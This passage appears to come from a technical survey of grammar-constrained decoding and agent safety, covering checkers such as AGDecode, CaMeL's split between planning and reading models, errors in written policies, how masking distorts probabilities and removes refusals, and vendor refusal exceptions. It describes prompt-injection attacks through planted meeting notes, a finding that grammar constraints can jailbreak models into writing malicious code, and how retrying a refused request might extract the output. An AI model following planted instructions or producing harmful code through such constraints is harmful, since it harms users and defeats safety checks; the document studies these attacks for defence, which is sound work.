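One failure under the grammar-only constraint is especially relevant to safety filters because the grammar let ordinary prose through even though it had no free-text field. The language allows a function call to consist of names separated by spaces, so when CodeLlama 7B wrote an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", the parser accepted it as a series of function calls. The equivalence check blocks such sentences because their words are undefined variables.

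A stricter check also creates new ways to get stuck. If a model declares a value as constant and later needs to change it, the type checker blocks the change, and the model cannot go back to revise the declaration, which was legal. *ChopChop* reports that models usually fail to recover from this. Some add only blank space or comments, and in the worst cases they write deeply nested arithmetic until the checker runs out of time. The check mostly added 50 to 230 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama 13B needed about 81 milliseconds to generate one.

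### Null pointers and division by zero

Some faults depend on values as well as types. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, present a system that checks for such faults in C, and give this unfinished program as an example:

`void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;`

`malloc` requests memory and returns its address, or NULL if the request fails. The last statement divides 16 by `num` and stores the result at that address. The code is grammatical and its types are correct, but it has two possible faults, because `x` may be NULL and `num` may be zero. Code added afterwards cannot prevent either fault, because it runs only after the division and the store. If the policy forbids these faults for every possible input, this text is not a completable prefix.

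The model can avoid both problems by writing a test before the last statement:

`if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;`

The program now reaches the division only if `x` holds a real address and `num` is not zero, so the checker can allow it.

AGDecode tracks such facts with an attribute grammar, which attaches information to each symbol of an ordinary grammar and equations to each rule. The rule for division, for example, passes known facts about the variables from the left-hand expression to the right-hand one and requires the divisor to be non-zero. Placeholders stand for the parts of the program the model has not yet written. AGDecode translates all of this into logical clauses and uses Z3 to check whether the placeholders can be filled so that no execution causes a fault.

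Z3 may answer yes or no, or fail to answer in time. Rice's theorem implies that no solver can avoid such failures for all programs without sometimes being wrong. AGDecode has two ways of handling them:

- In conservative mode, it rejects the token. Every accepted prefix then has a proof behind it, but the model may lose valid programs.
- In speculative mode, it accepts the token and checks the longer text again later. The guarantee lapses until a later query confirms everything written so far.

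The evaluation used speculative mode with a five-second limit per query. CodeLlama 13B wrote functions for 77 C tasks at three randomness settings, and AGDecode checked for null pointers, division by zero and uninitialized variables. Between 22% and 25% of the queries timed out. The median time to reject an invalid token was one or two milliseconds, but confirming a valid one took between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds.

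The time depended mainly on where the text broke off. After `arr[i`, the index might be `i`, a longer expression such as `i + 1`, or another name that begins with `i`, and the solver has to consider all of them. Once the statement is complete, only one possibility remains. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if a check fails. Their prototype cannot go back, so it could not replace the token responsible when a late query found a fault.

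There is little evidence that AGDecode makes programs safer. The paper does not count faulty programs with and without the system. Its main example is a single function that begins with `assert(arr)`, a statement that stops the program if `arr` is NULL. When the researchers removed that line, AGDecode blocked a later use of `arr[`.

The proof in this example also depends on how the program is compiled. C compilers leave out assertions when a developer builds a program with the NDEBUG setting, which is common in released software. A program that AGDecode approved because of its assertion could then run without it. The prototype lacks a full model of memory, so it cannot guarantee memory safety in general.

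### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An agent that reads emails and web pages also faces prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes several designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Fixed answer formats can help achieve this if one model reads the text and another acts, as in the systems described earlier.

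CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work in this way. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the client whose address is in the meeting notes:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. An interpreter runs the program. For the extraction step it calls a second model, which reads the notes but has no access to tools.
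3. The interpreter stores the second model's answer in a variable, with a label that records where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the report, the interpreter runs a policy function. The function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

Someone who plants instructions in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. The attacker can still change the address, though. A grammar that restricts the second model's answer to the form of an email address accepts both `attacker@example.com` and the client's real address. To prevent this attack, the policy can use the label to refuse to send reports to an address from a source that outsiders can edit.

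According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

Free text is harder to control. If the user wants a summary of the notes, the second model's answer has to include a field that accepts any text, and that field can carry planted instructions. These instructions still cannot alter the plan, but a person reading the summary might follow a false link, or another agent might treat part of it as a command. The policy function can check where the summary came from but not whether it is accurate.

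CaMeL's planning model writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that this form still allows features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, such as variables whose types can change and code that inspects itself. It recommends a purpose-built language with limited loops and simple conditions instead. A grammar for that language could then keep the planning model from writing anything else.

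The principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* makes agents more secure but less flexible. An agent that follows it cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because that would let untrusted text choose the actions. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model.

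### Errors in the written policy

Someone has to write the policy that each of these systems enforces, and even the published examples contain gaps. The refund policy in the Agent-C tests requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation of the policy, accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text `gift_card`. It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's card would go through unless the refund tool has its own check.

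The rule for reading orders is both too strict and too loose. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the printed formula mentions only the email tool. Used alone, the formula would block customers who give their name and postcode. It would also let an impostor who knows Sofia Li's email address read her orders, since it requires only that the address match the order's owner. This second fault comes from the policy itself, so even a perfect translation would reproduce it.

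A developer can also choose the wrong kind of rule. Suppose an agent reads an order, identifies the customer, and reads the order again.

| Rule | First read | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Before(read, identify) | blocked | never happens in this form |
| Seq(identify, read) | allowed | accepted |

The Seq rule accepts the session because an identification is followed by a read, even though the first read had already disclosed the order. The rule also requires both calls, so it would prevent a session from ending normally if the customer only wanted the shop's opening hours. Z3 would enforce either rule exactly as written.

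Language models can help write policies, but the tests so far are limited. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B had the same conformance and utility with the translated rules as with the hand-written ones. But ordinary customers rarely try to exploit a missing rule, so the adversarial tasks would have been a better test.

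Grammars are also hard to write correctly. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, found at least 59 specialised languages in the interfaces of Amazon's cloud services. Many such languages have no public grammar. Their agent, Autogrammar, learns a grammar from documentation and from records of programs that ran or failed. They wanted grammars that block incorrect programs without blocking correct ones, which suggests that precision here is the share of rejected programs that were invalid, and recall is the share of invalid programs that the grammar rejected. The table gives the average scores for a language used to search activity logs.

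| Version of Autogrammar | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions on the agent | 99.9% | 55.5% |
| Limits on time and repeated work | 98.9% | 17.6% |
| Same limits, no documentation | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Same limits, no records of past programs | 11.3% | 30.6% |

High precision keeps a grammar from blocking valid programs, but a safety filter also needs high recall. A grammar with a recall of 17.6% would let through more than four-fifths of the invalid programs in the test. The last row shows how poor a grammar can be when its author works only from the manual. Both scores measure only whether a program is valid in the language, and a valid query can still retrieve another customer's data.

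Autogrammar's agent must follow rules about the order of its actions, and the software enforces them by asking the model to choose again when it breaks a rule. One rule stops the agent from generating tests for the same grammar twice. Its formula means "at every step, if the agent generates tests for this grammar, it never does so again". Moving one bracket would change the meaning to "if the agent generates tests for this grammar at every step, it never does so again". No normal run meets that condition, so the altered rule would forbid nothing.

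A rule that forbids nothing never causes an error message, and it passes every test of acceptable behaviour. Developers therefore need to test a policy with sessions it should reject, such as one that sends a refund to a stranger's gift card or one that reads an order before identifying the user. They also need sessions it should accept, because a rule that blocks every refund would pass the gift card test.

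## How masking changes the model's probabilities and its refusals

Masking changes how often the model chooses each permitted output, and it can prevent the model from declining to answer. Every finished output is still guaranteed to belong to L(G), but both effects matter for safety because a permitted output can be the wrong one.

### Masking and conditioning

Alpay and Senturk illustrate the first effect with a grammar that permits only two strings, `a` and `ba`. Their model chooses its next token with these probabilities:

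| Output so far | `a` | `b` | End signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| `a` | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| `b` | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| `ba` | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The mask allows both letters at the start, so their probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. After either letter, it allows only one continuation, so the masked model writes `a` 60% of the time and `ba` 40% of the time.

Now suppose the same model runs 10,000 times without a mask. On average, it writes exactly `a` 600 times and `ba` 40 times, and the other 9,360 outputs are invalid. Of the 640 valid outputs, 6.25% are `ba`. Keeping only the valid outputs is equivalent to conditioning the model on a valid output, which preserves the relative probabilities of the valid strings. The mask makes `ba` over six times as likely as conditioning does, because masking doesn't account for how rarely the unmasked model follows `b` with `a`.

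The general formula needs one new quantity. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from the text *x*, finishes with a member of L(G). If *p*(*v* | *x*) is the model's ordinary probability for token *v*, conditioning changes it to:

*p*(*v* | *x*, valid) = *p*(*v* | *x*) × *h*(*xv*) / *h*(*x*)

In the example, *h* is 0.1 after `a`, 0.01 after `b` and 0.064 at the start, so the conditioned probability of starting with `b` is 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.064 = 0.0625. Masking ignores differences in *h* between permitted tokens. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when *h* is the same after every permitted token.

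They also show that the KL divergence between the two at one step is at most the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest *h* to the smallest. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. For the first token in the example, the limit is about 2.3 and the actual divergence is 0.47. If a model nearly always writes valid output, *h* is close to 1 after every likely token and the mask changes little. The distortion can be large when the model would often break the format.

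Masking can distort a model's output even when the model assigns every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. There are 17 such strings, 16 of which start with 1, so the model should write `00000` once in 17 attempts. With a mask, it does so half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only zeros can follow a 0.

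Because of these differences, safety tests need to use the same mask as the deployed system. An operator might run an agent without a mask and find that a risky but permitted action makes up 6% of its valid plans. With the mask on, the same action could make up 40%.

### Ways to correct the probabilities

Computing *h* exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is not feasible for a large language model. The simplest exact method avoids this calculation by generating whole outputs without a mask until one is valid. This takes about 16 attempts on average in the `a` and `ba` example, and could take thousands with a strict grammar.

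Grammar-aligned decoding, which dates from 2024, uses earlier outputs to adjust the probabilities of later ones. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts out like a mask, so its first outputs are as distorted as a mask's. After it draws `ba`, it records that the model gave 99% of its probability to a forbidden token after `b`, and it reduces the weight of `b` in later draws. Its estimates improve with each output.

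Sequential Monte Carlo methods generate several drafts at once. Each draft has a weight, and at every step the algorithm multiplies it by the share of probability that the mask left in place. Suppose six drafts in the example start with `a` and four with `b`. The next step multiplies the weight of each `a` draft by 0.1 and each `b` draft by 0.01, giving totals of 0.6 and 0.04. The `b` drafts now have 6.25% of the weight, which is the correct share. The algorithm can then copy the heavier drafts and drop the lighter ones. The amount of computation grows with the number of drafts, because the model must extend each one.

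*Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars* (Maene and Van den Broeck, 2026) instead estimates *h* with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving among a fixed number of hidden states. The model is simple enough to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, using a chart like CYK's that stores probabilities instead of yes/no entries. The grammar must be unambiguous, or the sum would count some strings more than once. Repeating the calculation at every step takes total time cubic in the length of the output.

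Their faster method, CTRL-CFG, looks only *k* tokens ahead and computes the probability that the text will still be completable at that point. With *k* = 0 it is an ordinary mask, and as *k* grows it approaches the full calculation. Its running time grows linearly with output length, but the grammar must be LL(1), meaning the next symbol alone always determines which rule applies. They tested it on chemical formulas, comparing methods at equal diversity because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by repeating one valid molecule. With *k* = 4, a small Gemma 4 model produced as many valid molecules as a masked model about twice its size, and ran 8.3% faster. For each of the three classes of molecule, they first had to train a hidden Markov model on 90,000 samples from Gemma.

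Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, uses information that the grammar engine already has. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask, label each one valid or invalid, and train a small statistical model on them to estimate *h* from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this estimate to the logit of each permitted token. It never permits a token that the mask forbids, so the format guarantee still holds.

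The table gives averages over 14 small grammars for logical formulas, with Mistral 7B as the language model. Lower divergence means the output is closer to correct conditioning.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, after at most 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

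ASAp did worse than the mask it was meant to correct, probably because 100 samples were too few for it to learn from. More samples would have taken far longer. *The Parser Already Knows* reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output on a full SQL grammar. SHIM's SQL results were weaker than those in the table. The logistic regression reduced the divergence on three of four queries but raised it from 0.251 to 0.375 on the only one that joined two tables. SHIM also needs new training data for each grammar and language model.

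*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to change the language model itself. The method has the model generate several outputs under the mask and trains it to favour the better ones, without using correct answers. It ranks the outputs using two scores from the original model, which measure how likely the output is given the input and how well the model can reconstruct the input from the output. Training with both scores improved on ordinary masking in every test, while training with either score alone sometimes made the results worse.

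Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model. Generation after training takes no longer than with a mask alone, but a new grammar requires new training. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 75 to 79 at finding names in text. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely drafts, reached 86 without this training but used roughly three times the computation.

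Tuccio and colleagues also ran sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts on the smallest model, adding checks that the output was faithful to the input. This took about ten times as much computation as a mask. It raised the score for finding names from 43 to 58 but lowered the score for translation into sign-language notation from 34 to 24, so correcting the mask's distortion does not always produce better answers.

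### Whether format constraints lower answer quality

Developers often tell a model to write JSON and also enforce the format with a mask. The instruction and the mask can have separate effects, and recent studies disagree about which does more harm.

*The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output reduced accuracy for most combinations of open model, task and format, whether or not a mask enforced the format. This suggests that much of the loss comes from having to reason and produce a format in the same output. Recent closed models seemed to have overcome the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes most of the loss to the mask. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing the grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B.

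*Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that the mask consistently improved results when the prompt and the expected format matched the grammar. The conditioning formula helps explain why. A prompt that describes the format makes valid output more likely, so *h* moves closer to 1 and the mask distorts the model's probabilities less. A mask that enforces a format the model gives low probability is more likely to push it towards continuations it would rarely have generated.

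These studies used different models and tasks, so the disagreement may not be a real contradiction. Llama-3.1-8B is also an old model by current standards. Still, the results give developers a reason to test their own model with and without the mask. Such comparisons also need a generous token limit. In one early test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen's accuracy appeared to be only 27% because the test had cut off the model's reasoning.

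Small models are at greater risk of giving a wrong answer in a valid format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following a rigid schema can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity, leaving less for solving the problem.

*The Format Tax* reports that letting the model reason before the constraint begins recovers most of the lost accuracy. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this within a single output by using a trigger token to switch the constraint on. XGrammar-2 does much the same for tool calls. The application must then use only the constrained part of the output.

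Anthropic warns that a JSON schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

### When the grammar has no place for a refusal

If the grammar excludes refusals, the mask sets their probability to zero and the model has no way to decline. The methods above cannot restore refusals, because conditioning discards every output outside L(G).

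The same applies when a model is willing to answer but lacks the information. In the sales example from the first section, the `demo_requested` field must be true or false. Suppose an email does not mention a demonstration, and a model without a mask would respond as in the second column:

| Start of the answer | No mask | Mask without `null` | Mask with `null` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The email does not say" | 94% | 0% | 0% |
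| `true` | 3% | 60% | 50% |
| `false` | 2% | 40% | 33% |
| `null` | 1% | 0% | 17% |

In the third column, the chance of a false report rises from 3% to 60%, and the sales team receives an ordinary-looking `true`. Adding `null` to the grammar helps only a little unless the prompt explains that `null` means "the email does not say".

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation warns that the model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it still tries to follow the schema. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

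### What vendors exempt from the guarantee

Vendors handle safety refusals outside the schema. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the company's launch announcement, OpenAI said that the model could still refuse unsafe requests and that a separate `refusal` value would mark those responses. The promise that the output matches the schema applies only if there is no refusal and nothing interrupts the response. In effect, the service permits every string in L(G) and refusals as well, and it labels which kind the application has received. The current documentation of both companies lists several exceptions:

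| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | separate `refusal` field, which need not fit the schema | stop reason `refusal`, which takes precedence over the schema |
| Token limit reached | response may be incomplete | response may be incomplete |
| Filter stops the output | JSON may be incomplete | stop reason `refusal`, with the type of violation |
| Minimum or maximum for a number | supported, except on fine-tuned models | not supported |

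An application must therefore check the status of a response before using its contents. On Anthropic's service, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the service's classifiers can also intervene while a response is streaming. An application that acts on each field as it arrives could carry out part of an output that the service then refuses.

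The same guide distinguishes these classifier refusals from those the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. Neither this guide nor Anthropic's page on structured outputs explains how the mask would allow such a refusal. Developers who rely on the model to refuse should test this case with their own schema.

Some parts of a schema may never reach the mask. Suppose a developer limits a payment with `maximum: 500` and uses one of Anthropic's software libraries. The service does not support this limit, so most of the library's helper functions remove it from the schema and add it to the field's description instead. The model can then write 5,000. Only some helpers catch the error by checking the finished response against the original schema. A developer who sends the schema directly to the service gets an error message.

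Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of listed values. If a schema permits `Conversation topic 3`, the model may return `Conversation Topic 3` with no warning. This rarely matters for a topic label, but it could for a file name on a case-sensitive system. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values and to avoid lists in which two entries differ only in capitalisation. The application can then replace the model's version with the approved one.

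The number of tools can limit the guarantee too. Anthropic enforces schemas for at most 20 tools per request and suggests reserving enforcement for tools where a violation would cause real problems. An agent with 50 tools would have at least 30 whose inputs the grammar does not control.

### Training models to stay safe inside the format

Zhang, Lu and Li found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) that a grammar constraint can weaken a model's refusals. They propose a remedy, CodeShield, which trains the model to write harmless code when it cannot refuse in words.

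The training uses 2,000 harmful coding requests, each paired with an ordinary refusal, a harmful program and five unrelated harmless programs. The researchers train the model to prefer the refusal to the harmless programs, and the harmless programs to the harmful one. The model should then refuse in words whenever the format allows it and otherwise write a harmless program. The harmless programs vary widely, so the safe behaviour does not depend on one fixed pattern. The researchers also include 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's skills.

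They compared this with training that uses only ordinary refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to harmful output under a grammar constraint, averaged over two benchmarks. The last two columns show the share of ordinary programming problems each model solved on its first attempt, before and after CodeShield.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: ordinary refusal training | Harmful: CodeShield | Solved: before | Solved: after |
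|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83% | 77% | 6% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 46% | 6% | 49% | 52% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 67% | 47% | 8% | 54% | 47% |

Ordinary refusal training worked much better when the models could answer freely. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it reduced the share of harmful answers to 5% without a constraint but only to 77% with one. Safety training in ordinary language therefore may not carry over to a restricted format, so developers have to test free and restricted output separately.

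Zhang and colleagues call the effect on ordinary programming acceptable, but LLaMA3-8B lost almost seven percentage points. It lost slightly more with ordinary refusal training, so the loss may come from extra training in general. Against an attacker who knew about CodeShield, the share of harmful outputs stayed below 13% for all three models. A language model labelled the harmful outputs, and its labels matched human judgements on 87% of a sample of 100. All three models are small and old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

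The remedy also prevents the application from telling when the model has declined, because a harmless program that ignores the request looks like a successful answer. This may be acceptable for code that a person will read, but it would work poorly for tool calls, where even an unrelated call might send a message or change a record. A tool grammar can instead include an action for declining, and the developer can train or instruct the model to use it.

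### Who should control the grammar

On a commercial service, customers usually write the schema, and they may not think to include a way for the model to decline. The vendor is better placed to guarantee one, since a refusal signal outside the schema works with every schema. The customer then controls the format of an answer but cannot force the model to give one.

This arrangement is not available for open models, because whoever runs the model also runs the grammar engine. The model's developer therefore cannot add a refusal signal or keep one in place. Training such as CodeShield is one of the few protections that stay with the model.

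Inside an application, the operator should write the grammar or generate it from trusted data. If users or outside documents could change the grammar, those changes could remove any rule, including the one that lets the model decline. An operator who lets users supply their own grammars needs a refusal signal that those grammars cannot affect.

Including a way to decline in every grammar can cause problems. The receiving program may need a definite value, and a model that declines too readily is less useful. An attacker could also put text in an email that makes the model decline, which would stop the application from processing the email. For example, a spam filter that delivers every message its model declines to judge would deliver the attacker's message.

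These are mostly problems with what the application does next. The spam filter could hold such messages for a person to check, and a payment system could make no payment. An extra value also lets a field carry only slightly more hidden information, since going from two values to three raises the maximum from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The case for omitting the extra value is strongest when one of the permitted answers is already safe, as with a controller that can always choose to stop a machine.

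When no answer is a safe default, the application needs to give the model a way to decline, and it should distinguish a lack of information from a safety refusal. If the model lacks information, it can return a value such as `null`, and the application can then look elsewhere or ask the user. If the application handled a safety refusal the same way and asked the model again, repeated attempts might eventually produce the output the model had declined to give.
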